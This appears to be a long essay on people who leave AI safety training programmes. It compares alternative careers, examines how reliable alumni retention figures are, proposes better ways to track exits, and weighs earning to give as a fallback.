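Some people who leave AI safety go into academic research on other topics. One alumnus in the 2024 MATS survey was a postdoc working on subjects unrelated to alignment and still thought about alignment research in their spare time. Academia offers more freedom over working hours than most companies, and skills in statistics or machine learning carry over. But postdoc salaries in the US often start at little more than $60,000, and the contracts are short, so academia doesn't help someone who left for lack of money or security.

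Data science, the analysis of an organisation's data to guide its decisions, uses many of the same skills as empirical safety research. US data scientists earned a median wage of about $113,000 in 2024. But Segal and Rachitsky found that 38% of people in data and analytics feared losing their jobs to AI, compared with 22% of all respondents.

Consulting suits people from policy and operations better than the technical jobs do. It teaches them to manage projects and deal with senior officials and executives, which helps prepare them for the chief-of-staff jobs that safety organisations struggle to fill. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues place management analysts, the category that includes many consultants, in the second most AI-exposed group of occupations, where employment of young workers has also declined.

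The table compares the five destinations for someone in the US. Hours and free time vary a great deal between employers.

| Destination | Pay | Difficulty of entry | Free time | Overlap with safety work | Ease of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Median about $133,000 | Hard for beginners, moderate with experience | Moderate, often better at small companies | High for research engineering, low for routine product work | Easy, apart from unreceived shares |
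| Quantitative finance | Often $200,000 to $300,000 for graduates at top firms, plus bonus | Very hard | Limited, with little flexibility while markets are open | Moderate for researchers, lower for traders | Bonus dates, deferred pay and notice can delay a move |
| Academic research | Often $60,000 to $70,000 for a postdoc | Hard, and usually requires a PhD | Flexible, but hours can be long | Depends on the subject | Easy at the end of a contract |
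| Data science | Median about $113,000 | Hard for beginners | Moderate | Moderate, mainly statistics and experiments | Easy |
| Consulting | Median about $101,000 | Hard at the best-known firms | Little, especially with travel | Low for technical work, moderate for policy and operations | Fairly easy, though some firms reclaim signing bonuses |

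## How many alumni leave, and how reliable are the figures?

Training programmes publish how many of their alumni stay in AI safety, but none publishes how many have gone into software engineering, finance or other unrelated work, so readers can only estimate that number from the share who don't stay. The largest fellowships report that about 80% of alumni stay, which would suggest that at most a fifth have left. But they have not published their method, and the main survey with a known response rate is compatible with anything from about a third to nine-tenths of alumni staying.

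### Figures from MATS

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 people (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on control, which means preventing an AI system from doing harm even if its aims are wrong. Another 29% were researching alignment independently. One person (1.4%) was working on capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. MATS published no breakdown of what the remaining 21%, about 15 people, were doing.

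Respondents chose their own categories, and the line between safety and capabilities work was unclear. MATS first reported that 7% worked on capabilities. It then removed two people who had not finished the programme in the period covered and two who had replied only in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Including the two late replies would have given 4.1%, or 3 of 74. In job descriptions quoted by MATS, one of these three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, and another combined pretraining with alignment there. The third was at an incubator working on "AI safety-boosting startups", which many people would call safety work. Some members of safety teams at AI companies had also selected both safety and capabilities.

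MATS later said in recruitment material for its summer 2026 fellowship that about 80% of alumni now worked directly in AI safety or security. An email from Eric Dhan, of MATS's operations staff, limits this figure to people who graduated before 2025, which sensibly leaves out those who were still on the programme or had just finished. But MATS doesn't explain in either notice how many alumni it had located, when it checked, or whether it counts an independent researcher with no funding as working in safety.

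When MATS published the 2024 survey, it said it was also tracing where every alumnus had ended up, mostly from public information, and would share the results separately. The 80% may come from that search. If so, it is better evidence than the survey, because it doesn't depend on alumni replying. But outsiders can't check the figure without knowing how many alumni MATS traced and what categories it used.

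Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, has said that its long-term career data show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. He did not publish the data or define either kind of job. The ratio is much lower than the survey's, in which 35 people had alignment jobs and one worked on capabilities. AI companies may have hired more alumni since 2024, alumni who worked on capabilities may have been less likely to answer the survey, or MATS may have classified some jobs differently from the people who held them. The published figures don't show which of these explains the difference.

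The most recent data come from a survey in the third quarter of 2025, which drew 123 replies. The analysis uses MATS data, but the website that carries it names no author and gives only the date it was generated, 10 May 2026. Whoever made it had MATS's internal application scores and mentor ratings, and it recommends changes to MATS's next selection round, so it almost certainly comes from someone at MATS or working for it. Its notes on software bugs "saved to project memory" suggest that an AI coding tool did much of the work.

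The analysis gives two incompatible retention rates. It covers 106 respondents from the fourth cohort onwards, and MATS's table shows what share of each cohort worked at an AI safety organisation. Weighting those shares by cohort size gives 101 of 106 people, or 95%, but the summary below the table gives "50–80%+". The table also places 86 of the 106, or 81%, at frontier companies, so most of these alumni would have to work somewhere that counts as both a safety organisation and a frontier company. Anthropic's safety teams might qualify, but they could hardly employ that many people.

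The summary also wrongly reports that alumni credited MATS with connections and a stronger CV more often than with better skills. Better skills was the most common answer, chosen by 32 people, compared with 30 for the CV and 24 for connections. Such errors make it unwise to rely on either retention rate. According to the analysis, the survey was voluntary and attracted successful alumni, so its results should serve only as an upper bound.

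### The largest dataset

Christopher Clay reviewed the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* His preliminary result was that around 80% were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. The largest groups came from MATS (218), GovAI (118), the Cambridge fellowship ERA (84) and Pivotal (67). No programme commissioned the work, which removes one obvious source of bias.

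Clay produced that number quickly during a summer project. He used AI tools to extract the information, then judged by eye whether each person's job counted. When a reader asked for his definition, he said he hadn't used a formal one. Several readers were surprised that the percentage was so high. Clay answered that MATS had found about the same, but that match is weaker support than it seems, because MATS alumni make up much of his sample and the MATS figure has no published method either.

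The dataset also includes people who were still on a fellowship. Clay did not report how many, or whether he left them out of the calculation. Suppose 100 of the 647 were current fellows and he counted them all as working in safety. His 80% is about 518 people, so removing the fellows would leave 418 of 547 alumni working in safety, a retention rate of 76%. The correction is modest unless current fellows were a large part of the sample.

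Relying on LinkedIn could bias the figures more. Clay could find only alumni who mentioned their fellowship on their profiles, and not all do. Someone applying for safety jobs has good reason to list a safety fellowship, while a trader may see no point in it, so the figures may undercount people who left. Some people in sensitive security or government posts may also keep their profiles bare, which would bias the figures the other way, but there are probably fewer of them.

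A further 11% of the sample went on to another fellowship. The share was 20% for ERA alumni and 7% for MATS alumni. If people in their second or third training post count as working in AI safety, a high retention rate can partly reflect people who have not yet found a job. Clay also estimated that 4.5% of fellows, or about 30 people, had joined frontier AI companies outside the safety teams.

### Courses and smaller programmes

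Retention is much lower among people who have only taken an introductory course. BlueDot traced all 342 people accepted onto its 2022 alignment course, using their applications, LinkedIn pages, other public information and a survey in January 2024. It found 123 of them (36%) working on AI safety more or less full-time, compared with 18 when the course began. This is one of the better designs in the field, because the percentage is based on everyone BlueDot accepted, and BlueDot could still find people who ignored the survey. Many of the remaining 64% took the course out of curiosity and stayed in the jobs they had, so they should not all be counted as people who left AI safety.

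The difference between 36% and 80% helps explain Kidd's description of producing a researcher as a slow process "with a high drop-out rate". That is hard to reconcile with 80% retention if it refers to people who finish MATS, but it makes sense if most people drop out before they get a fellowship. A person studying alone can therefore learn very little about their own chances from the retention rate among fellows.

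AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into project teams under a research mentor, commissioned an outside assessment from Arb Research. For *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies, about 10% of the total. Seventeen of the 24 (71%) worked in AI safety or had side projects in it, and one had left the field. To correct for the low response, they also looked up 101 participants from three of the camps and found that 48 had published something on AI or AI safety. Both of Arb's directors had attended the camp, although Holton investigated independently.

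Other programmes publish less. The evaluator Laura Thomas-Walters reviewed 17 of them in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) and found that only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. LASR Labs, a small research programme, stated in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. The policy fellowship Talos gave a figure of 70% (58 of 83 people) in an appeal for donations. BlueDot currently claims that 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term. Kairos, which runs SPAR, raised $50 million partly on the basis of what it called a shallow retrospective of around 80 people.

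Reports from ARENA, a course of about four weeks in machine-learning engineering for safety, cover participants only up to the last day. At the end of the sixth round, four participants had confirmed offers of full-time safety work and 23 were applying or planning to apply. At the end of the seventh, four were in recruitment processes and another 24 were applying or planning to apply. After one round, two of 33 participants had turned against a career in safety. These numbers measure intentions, and because few of the field's advertised jobs suit beginners, many of those who were planning to apply may have ended up elsewhere.

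More evidence may exist in private. MATS said in a reply to Thomas-Walters's review that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the findings.

### Inferring exits from what is left over

No programme has a category for alumni who leave for unrelated paid work. The closest figure is the number left after subtracting everyone who works in safety, which was about 15 people in the 2024 MATS survey. One was a postdoc working on other topics, but the rest could have been PhD students, civil servants, job seekers or software engineers at a bank.

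Combining figures narrows this somewhat. If 80% of MATS alumni work in safety and Kidd's ratio applies to the same people, another 10% work on capabilities, which doesn't count as an exit. That leaves at most 10% in unrelated work. In Clay's data, subtracting the 80% in safety and the 4.5% at frontier companies leaves about 15%. The programmes' own figures therefore suggest that perhaps one fellow in ten is in unrelated work at any given time, and possibly fewer, because the remainders also include students and unemployed people.

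A December 2024 follow-up covered 18 of the 36 fellows who had taken part in the MATS extension. MATS reported that 61% (11 people) were working full-time on safety and 22% (four people) were doing some safety-related work. The remaining three were probably the three fellows who had no job, not people who had left for other careers. The only likely exit, the one person known to be building skills in an unrelated industry, was therefore presumably counted among the four doing some safety-related work.

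The same could happen at AI Safety Camp, where Holton and Yagudin's 71% includes people with side projects. A web developer who spends Sundays on a safety paper would count as retained in their survey, although by occupation that person has left the field or never entered it. The share of alumni not counted as retained is therefore not a firm upper limit on exits unless the programme counts only paid jobs.

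Programmes have little reason to count exits separately. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023) counts alumni who return to academia or industry as successes if they do more work relevant to alignment or acquire skills that could get them hired later. This is a reasonable view of a programme's purpose, since a physicist who spends three years as a software engineer and then joins a safety team has benefited from the fellowship. But programmes need to check whether these alumni are later hired, which they can only do by keeping track of them while they are away.

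### What the missing replies could hide

Some alumni don't answer surveys. This non-response biases the results if their jobs differ from those of alumni who do answer. The size of the possible error in the 2024 MATS survey is easy to calculate.

If the 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, of whom 85 did not respond. Of the 72, 56 had an alignment job or were researching independently. Retention could therefore be anywhere from 36% (56 of 157), if none of the 85 were doing either, to 90% (141 of 157), if all of them were. The published 78% is correct only if non-respondents were as likely to have stayed as respondents.

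If *r* is the response rate and *p* is the share of respondents who stayed, the lowest possible retention rate is *r* × *p* and the highest is *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*). The gap between them is 1 − *r* regardless of *p*, so a 46% response rate leaves a gap of 54 percentage points. The table also shows the result without independent researchers, whose income is often insecure, and for the much smaller AI Safety Camp survey.

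| Survey and measure | Replies | Share of respondents | If no non-respondent qualifies | If every non-respondent qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS 2024, alignment job or independent research | 72 of about 157 | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| MATS 2024, alignment job only | 72 of about 157 | 49% | 22% | 76% |
| AI Safety Camp, safety work or side project | 24 of 249 | 71% | 7% | 97% |

The range for exits is even less informative. It runs from one person, the postdoc, to 64% of alumni if all 15 unexplained respondents and all 85 non-respondents took unrelated jobs.

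The extremes are unlikely, because the non-respondents surely included both people working in safety who were too busy to fill in a form and people who weren't working in safety. In a middle case, where non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to have stayed, about 33 of the 85 non-respondents would be in the field and overall retention would be 57%.

AI Safety Camp is a rare case in which alumni were both surveyed and looked up. In the survey, 4 of 24 respondents (17%) called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Holton and Yagudin traced 101 participants and judged that 8 (8%) had plausibly changed direction towards AI safety after attending. The survey rate was about twice the traced rate, though the two methods measured slightly different things. The assessors also calculated a worst case, assuming that nobody who ignored the survey had changed direction,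 which gave 4 of 249, or 1.6%. They preferred the figure from tracing and put the rate at 5 to 10%.

A gap that large would be surprising at MATS, where the response rate was nearly five times as high. Still, the later claim of 80% seems high given the survey. For 80% of the same 157 people to be in the field, about 70 of the 85 non-respondents (82%) would have to be there, a slightly higher share than among respondents. That could have happened if some people found jobs between 2024 and 2026, and the 80% also covers later cohorts and includes security work. But the two figures agree only if people who didn't answer MATS's survey were no more likely to leave than people who did.

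### Why one date is not enough

Most of these figures record what people were doing on a single date. Anyone who left and came back before then looks the same as someone who never left. Möhn, who spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher, would have counted as an independent researcher in 2019 and as someone who had left the field a year later.

A retention rate doesn't show how many people left the field and came back. Suppose 100 people finish a fellowship and start safety work, and each year 10% of those in the field leave and 20% of those outside return. These rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones. The number in the field would be 90 after one year, 83 after two, and 78 after three. A survey at that point would report 78% retention, but only 73 people would have worked in safety the whole time. Of the 27 who had left at least once, five would be back.

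Programmes also differ in what they count. MATS reports where alumni work now, while LASR Labs reports how many "have gone on to work" in the field, which could include someone who spent a year at a safety organisation and is now a trader. The two measures can produce quite different figures for the same people, as with these five invented alumni three years after a fellowship.

| History since the fellowship | Ever had a safety job? | Has one now? | Safety job or side project now? | Ever exited? |
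|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher throughout | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety researcher for a year, then a trader | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Software engineer for two years, then a safety researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software engineer throughout, co-writes safety papers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No job, still applying | No | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **3 of 5** | **2 of 5** | **3 of 5** | **3 of 5** |

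A programme could truthfully report either 60% or 40% retention for this group. A reader could not tell from either figure that three of the five had taken unrelated work at some point, or that one of those three had come back.

Recent cohorts tend to have more people still in safety at the time of a survey because their members have had less time to leave. Most MATS fellows go on to an extension funded by MATS, so they are still doing safety research there soon after the main programme. The 2025 survey took place around the end of the summer programme, and 33 of the 106 people analysed came from that cohort or its extension. The table lists 32 of those 33 at a safety organisation, compared with 18 of the 20 respondents from the three oldest groups. Even if the table's categories were reliable, this comparison would be weak evidence of how long people stay.

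Growth makes this worse, because a programme that takes more people every year always has a large share of recent graduates among its alumni. Its overall retention rate can stay high even if many people leave after the third year.

MATS's acceptance rate has fallen sharply since 2022, so later cohorts may also be better prepared and may well find jobs more easily. Each cohort also looked for work at a different time, with different employers hiring. A fairer comparison would look at each cohort the same number of months after it finished. This would give everyone the same amount of time to leave, though it would still mix the effects of selection with those of the job market.

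Some people who count as retained are close to giving up. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey had been applying for years to any safety job compatible with their constraints, found short-term grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt they would make a difference. If surveyed a year later, this person might have had a safety job or an unrelated one.

### Retention and what a programme causes

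Programmes choose applicants who are already committed to AI safety, so a high retention rate doesn't show that a programme keeps people in the field. In the 2024 MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most significant result, because people that motivated are the most likely to have entered the field on their own.

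In BlueDot's course analysis, the number of people working on safety rose by 105, or 31 percentage points. Of these people, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to enter the field, and BlueDot claims the course got them there sooner. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believes most of them would be doing something else without the course. People who seem to have changed direction therefore account for at most about 6 of the 31 points. Holton and Yagudin reduced their estimate in a similar way. They found that 21 of 101 participants published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp, then excluded those with earlier research experience in related subjects, which left the eight.

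A person who would not have entered the field on their own may still not increase the number of people working in it. Thomas-Walters points out that the job they took might otherwise have gone to someone equally good. This is quite likely for junior researchers and less likely for managers and policy specialists.

MATS says it mainly aims to speed up its fellows' progress. In its 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said the fellowship had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. People who believe advanced AI is only a few years away will consider six months valuable. But retention doesn't measure speed, because a programme that gets people into jobs a year early could have the same share of alumni in the field three years later as one that has no effect.

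A programme can achieve more despite lower retention. If it admits only people with safety publications, nearly all of them will probably stay in AI safety. A programme that also admits lawyers and electrical engineers may lose half its alumni, yet bring in more people who would otherwise never have entered the field. Ranking the two by retention would favour the one with more cautious admissions.

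Measuring a programme's effect requires a comparison with similar people who did not take part. None of the 17 programmes Thomas-Walters reviewed had published one, although all of them have records of rejected applicants. She proposes comparing people just above the admission cut-off with people just below it. Selection is imprecise enough that the two groups should be nearly alike, so a difference in their later careers would mostly reflect the programme. Economists call the formal version of this method a regression discontinuity design.

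The 63 people on MATS's waiting list for summer 2026, apart from any who later got a place, are a suitable comparison group. If 70% of the 126 people with offers and 50% of those on the waiting list were in safety jobs eighteen months after the decision, the 20-point gap would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. That gap would be enough to show that the programme probably made a difference, but a 10-point gap would be indistinguishable from chance. Most programmes are smaller than MATS and would have to pool their data.

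The comparison would also be imperfect because some rejected applicants join another fellowship. For them, the study would measure the advantage of MATS over, say, Pivotal, rather than over no fellowship. Kidd has written that the best option for many rejected applicants is a computer science PhD or an ordinary technology job. If that is right, following rejected applicants would also produce the best available evidence on exits, since it would cover people who prepared seriously for the field and didn't get in.

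Kidd has objected to a different proposal, which is to admit some applicants at random. He argues that mentors are volunteers who want to choose whom they work with, and that the field shouldn't waste their time on weaker fellows. His argument has some merit against random admission, but it doesn't apply to tracking applicants whom MATS has already rejected.

### A better way to count

Counting how many alumni leave is easier than measuring a programme's effect, because it needs no comparison group. It does need a list of everyone who started the programme, including those who dropped out. Each person should have a record even if they don't reply to emails, and the published results should include the number of people who could not be found. If ten out of 200 were missing, the lowest and highest possible retention rates would be only five percentage points apart.

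The programme should then check on everyone at fixed intervals after they finish, such as one, two, three and five years. It should record each person's jobs with start and end dates, which show when somebody left and whether they came back. LinkedIn supplies much of this for people who use it, and a short questionnaire could fill gaps and collect people's reasons for moving.

The programme should classify alumni by their paid work and separate unrelated jobs from the other outcomes that now fall into the remainder. A workable set of categories would be safety employment, funded independent safety research, further training in safety, other study, capabilities work at an AI company, related work in government or security, unrelated employment, no job, and unknown. Unpaid safety work, donations and plans to return would go in separate columns, so that a software engineer who writes safety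 papers at weekends counts as an exit but the papers are still recorded. Two people should classify the jobs independently, using written rules, and the programme should publish how often they disagreed.

None of this would take much work. Clay examined 647 profiles as part of a summer project. MATS had 446 fellows by early 2026, and at half an hour each, one person could trace them all in about six weeks. Applicants gave their details for a selection decision, not for a study of their careers, so privacy needs some care. Thomas-Walters suggests adding a consent question to future application forms, either asking past applicants for consent or documenting a legitimate interest, and publishing only totals. Kairos is building a consent-based shared database of participants and applicants, which could eventually cover people who move between programmes.

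Some programmes have begun to improve their reporting. ML4Good, which runs short training camps, responded to Thomas-Walters's review by publishing its impact assessment, with a response rate and an estimate for the people who hadn't replied. It also plans to follow rejected applicants from its next cohort. MATS is preparing a new analysis of its alumni, and could produce the first direct count of exits from a major fellowship by listing jobs unrelated to AI safety separately.

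## How does earning to give work as a fallback?

A trainee who can't find a safety job can still fund someone else's safety work. A trader may contribute more to the field by donating than by taking a research post that several other people could have filled. A software engineer's donations will usually contribute less, but an engineer with no safety job offer doesn't have to turn one down to earn to give.

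### Definition and conditions

80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* defines earning to give as taking a better-paid job than you otherwise would, believing the job is harmless or useful, and donating much of the extra income. People who do this typically give 20–50% of their total salary. The money should go to organisations they think are highly effective, meaning ones that work on large, neglected problems and could do more useful work with more money.

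An engineer who gives $1,000 a year to charity is not earning to give. Someone who has taken the 10% Pledge, a promise to donate a tenth of their income throughout their working life, may not be either, since people can take it without changing careers. The distinction is less clear for former trainees, many of whom would go back to software whether or not they planned to donate. 80,000 Hours also suggests earning to give for people who already have a well-paid job and don't want to leave, so it doesn't strictly require moving to a better-paid one. The size of the gift matters more to the recipient than the donor's reasons for taking the job.

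80,000 Hours doesn't think earning to give is the best choice for most people. It recommends considering it if you would do well in a high-paying job, haven't found a suitable direct job, want to build skills for later use, or are very unsure which problems are most important and want to be able to redirect your money later. Donating can help people stay engaged while they build skills, which matters to a trainee who hopes to return. The guide also favours fields that need money more than people, and it is debatable whether AI safety is one of them in 2026.

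80,000 Hours suggests asking an organisation whether it would rather have you on its staff or receive, say, $30,000 a year from you. A rejected applicant already knows that the organisation chose not to hire them, so they only need to ask how much it would value the donation.

### The arithmetic

Let *D* be the amount a person gives each year and *c* the full yearly cost of a researcher, including salary, payroll taxes, office space and computing. The gift pays for *D*/*c* researcher-years. If the person took a direct job instead, they would do *p* researcher-years of work a year, but the next-best candidate would have done *q*, so the job adds only *p* − *q*. Donating adds more when

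*D*/*c* > *p* − *q*.

The table uses invented but realistic numbers for two people. A researcher costs $150,000 a year, and both people would be average researchers, so *p* = 1.

| | Engineer | Trader |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and bonus | $150,000 | $400,000 |
| Share donated | 20% | 40% |
| Yearly gift (*D*) | $30,000 | $160,000 |
| Researcher-years added by donating | 0.2 | 1.07 |
| Added by a direct job if the next-best candidate is 70% as productive | 0.3 | 0.3 |
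| Added by a direct job that would otherwise stay empty | 1 | 1 |
| Added if nobody offers a direct job | 0 | 0 |

If both are offered a post that has a good second candidate, the engineer should take it and the trader should keep trading. If the post would otherwise stay empty, the engineer's labour is worth five times their donation, while the trader's labour and donation are worth about the same. If neither has an offer, donating is better than keeping the money.

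The result depends heavily on *q*. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (80,000 Hours, 2015) moved away from the organisation's earlier emphasis on the next-best candidate, partly because employers often leave a skilled job unfilled when they can't find a suitable substitute. In AI safety, that applies more to managers and policy specialists than to junior researchers. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that the displaced candidate's next job also matters. If they take another safety job that would have stayed empty, the field loses less than you would estimate from *q* alone.

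Donors are harder to replace, because the person who would otherwise have taken the trading job probably wouldn't have donated nearly as much. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* makes this exception for earning to give. But the researcher whom the donor supports might have found another grant. In that case the donation saves another funder money, and its value depends on what that funder does with the money. The 0.2 and 1.07 in the table are therefore upper estimates, unless the donor is unusually good at finding people whom nobody else would fund.

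Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* asked 25 people at a meeting for leaders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers, how much they valued their first choice for a job over their second. On average, they said it would take about $89,000 to make up for hiring their second choice for a junior post, and $455,000 for a senior one. To match the junior figure, the engineer in the table would have to donate for three years and the trader for about seven months.

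These averages are not very reliable because individual answers typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, a few large answers pull up the mean, and some respondents found the questions confusing. The survey also wasn't specific to AI safety.

Alex, a London trader, thinks such valuations often ignore that an organisation could attract better applicants for less by raising salaries. In a 2024 question-and-answer session, *AMA 10 years of earning to give*, he compares hiring to buying water. Clean water is worth thousands of dollars a year to him, but he wouldn't pay $1,000 for a year's supply, because he can get it for much less. Likewise, an organisation with the option of raising salaries shouldn't value a candidate at more than that would cost. He doubts that the gap in value between the top two candidates often exceeds the low six figures, except in jobs such as senior leadership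 that need a rare combination of skills. A reader quoted Abraham Rowe's much lower guess of under $10,000 a year for many junior roles. If Rowe is right, even the engineer's $30,000 is worth more than taking a contested junior post.

A trainee can use the same arithmetic to decide how long to keep applying. If the engineer started work now and donated for six years, they would add 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 researcher-years. If they instead spent the first year applying full-time, the remaining five years would add 1.5 in a contested safety job, or 1.0 through donations if the search failed. Applying full-time is better only if the chance of success is above 40%. For a job that would otherwise stay empty, success would add 5 researcher-years, so the break-even chance is only 5%. A manager whom employers can't easily replace should therefore persist much longer than a junior researcher. Both can apply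 in the evenings while earning, so the calculation matters only if searching full-time would improve their chances.

### Two donors

Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer in Boston, rejoined Google in 2017 to earn money to donate. Kaufman (2022) recalls in *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory* that he thought this probably wasn't the most useful thing he could do, but he hadn't found anything else that suited him. Earning to give was a fallback for him too, though he had not trained for AI safety.

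80,000 Hours uses him as its main example. In the example, he earns $250,000 a year and donates half, while the head of a nonprofit earns $65,000. 80,000 Hours says he could pay the salaries of several such people, but his $125,000 would cover just under two, before other employment costs. The example also ignores tax, treating the remaining $125,000 as money to live on. If a researcher costs $150,000 a year, his donation would pay for ten months of one researcher's work.

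His actual donations were often larger. In *Donations*, Kaufman lists what he and his wife, Julia Wise, have earned and given each year since 2008. They gave $128,556 in 2014, half of their joint income, and $400,000 in 2021, when they earned $782,000. Between 2018 and 2021 they gave about $1.1 million. Few engineers could match the later figures, because most earn far less.

Kaufman started reconsidering direct work in March 2022, partly because effective altruism had so much more money available. That June he left Google for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for signs of new pandemics in wastewater. The couple's income fell to about $154,000 a year in 2023 and 2024, and their donations fell to about $77,000 a year, from an average of $277,000 in his last four full years at Google. The move therefore reduced their donations by roughly $200,000 a year, or 1.3 researcher-years at the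 price used above.

In *Donating 80% while it still counts*, Kaufman (2026) thinks the change was well worth it, because many projects mainly lack dedicated people to start them. He and Wise drew on savings to donate 81% of their income in 2025 because they believe the next few years will largely decide whether very powerful AI turns out well.

Alex, the London trader, had less reason to want a different job. He enjoys trading, though before he discovered earning to give he had worried that it was a selfish choice. He strongly suspects that anyone who takes a finance job reluctantly, purely for the money, should stop. After graduating in 2013 he pledged 20% of his income and hoped to give much more. Over the following decade he and his wife donated about £1.5 million, or 46% of their combined gross income. They spent about £550,000, saved about the same amount and paid £700,000 in tax. They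 have three children, and their spending puts them at around the 90th percentile of British households.

He burned out in 2018, which greatly reduced his income and how much he could donate. One bad year can reduce a donor's giving for several years afterwards.

He thinks his best donations were probably early ones, to 80,000 Hours in 2014 and to Charity Science, a small charity group, in 2015. Both were short of money, and his gifts made up more than 15% of their budgets in those years. He now spends about 50 hours a year choosing where to donate, partly on checking whether his priorities are still right and partly on assessing particular organisations.

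Both careers show that some people can give away about half their income for a decade while raising children. They are much weaker evidence of what donations do for AI safety, because Alex gave about half his money to global poverty and most of the rest to building the effective altruism community, and Kaufman and Wise's largest gifts before 2022 went to similar causes. Both men also publish their accounts because they kept going, and someone who planned to donate but gave up after a year is much less likely to answer questions about it.

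### What a former trainee can add

Former trainees may be better than most donors at spotting good safety projects. They have read the research, and some know people who can't get funding. Shortly after Möhn announced he was leaving, Linsefors suggested that he become a "research sponsor". He could earn enough to live as he wanted and support one safety researcher, and he could also give that person feedback and discuss ideas with them. She argued that helping someone else succeed does as much good as doing the work yourself.

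Möhn liked the idea of supporting eager people and wanted to be the kind of mentor he had lacked. But he didn't want to evaluate proposals or decide whom to fund, because that would have meant keeping up with current research, which he disliked. He also doubted the usefulness of his own research, so he didn't see how he could judge anyone else's.

Other people who leave because they dislike research may feel the same. Those who left because they lacked money or a job are more likely to want to keep up with the field. Someone like Möhn could still have mentored a researcher a fund had already chosen, since choosing a person and supporting them take different skills.

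A small grant can fund months of work when the recipient is working alone. Möhn had lived on $5,000 a month, so the engineer's $30,000 would have supported him for six months. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* gives several examples from a programme that lets chosen individuals, called regrantors, award grants from a budget supplied by donors.

In July 2023, a $25,000 grant paid for Joseph Bloom to spend six months independently researching the inner workings of AI models. He released a software library that is now widely used in that field and went on to lead work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. That October, a $7,200 grant let Rob Long spend five weeks studying AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million.

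Manifund picked these cases for a fundraising appeal, so they are among its best results rather than typical ones, but they show that good grants don't always come from professional grantmakers. Marcus Abramovitch, one of the people behind Bloom's grant, used to be a hedge fund manager, according to Manifund's *Who we’d like as regrantors*. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* argues that the field has too few grantmakers. If so, a former trainee's judgement could be quite valuable in addition to their money.

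Using that judgement takes time. Manifund ideally wants regrantors to spend at least five hours a month talking to recipients and writing up grants. That is about 60 hours a year, slightly more than Alex spends on all his donations.

Alex is wary of this kind of giving. He thinks one-off grants to promising individuals take funders a lot of time to evaluate and leave recipients with less job security than most contractors. He also suspects that larger organisations are more productive, because they can share fixed costs and let employees specialise. Möhn's career, which ended when his grants did, supports the point about job security. A sponsor could reduce the insecurity by promising support for longer and giving several months' warning before stopping. But a sponsor who loses their job may have to break the promise, so a researcher with one sponsor is exposed to the sponsor's misfortunes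 as well as their own.

Paying an individual also takes some administration. In many countries donors get tax relief only on gifts to registered charities, and a donor-advised fund (an account that holds money already committed to charity) usually can't pay a researcher directly. The researcher needs a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the money and passes it on for an approved purpose. In *Why self fund your regranting*, Manifund offers to fill this role and handle contracts and payments for people who have at least $50,000 to donate in 2026 and want to choose the recipients themselves.

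The trader in the table would qualify easily, but the engineer wouldn't. The engineer could pool money with another donor, give to an existing fund, or pay the researcher directly and give up the tax relief.

### Harmful jobs

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated aim of earning to give. FTX collapsed in 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing, and a jury convicted him of fraud the following year. 80,000 Hours, which had promoted him as an example, says it is ashamed that it did. It advises against taking a harmful job in order to donate, even if the donations seem to outweigh the harm, because people who think they are an exception are almost always wrong.

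80,000 Hours thinks the danger is greatest for people who try to become extremely rich, because they may be tempted to act unethically to protect a fortune. It is much less worried about people in ordinary professional jobs. That seems right, since a salaried engineer has no fortune to protect and doesn't control customers' money.

Trading is more open to dispute. Alex thinks it is probably good for the world, because market makers help buyers and sellers trade at sensible prices. He acknowledges that an extra trader may add little now that markets are so fast, and that he may later regret his more recent work. He has an obvious interest in concluding that trading is good, but it would meet the definition even if it were neutral.

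Well-paid jobs that make AI systems more powerful are a harder case for a former safety trainee. Someone who believes this work increases the risk of a catastrophe can't consider it harmless, so taking such a job to fund safety research would break 80,000 Hours's rule.

### Donations that never happen

People who intend to donate may not follow through. New colleagues, a mortgage and children can all change what seems affordable. 80,000 Hours was very worried about this when it began, but has since seen many people keep to their plans. It recommends making a public pledge and spending time with other donors. Other donors had a powerful effect on Alex. Meeting traders who gave away more than 65% of their income made him ask why he couldn't do the same.

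A pledge is far from a guarantee that someone will keep giving. Five years after taking Giving What We Can's 10% Pledge, only about 30% of people are still recording donations with the organisation. Some of the others may be giving without recording it, but surveys of this group have found no clear sign that most are. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* reports that people drop out faster than the organisation had previously estimated.

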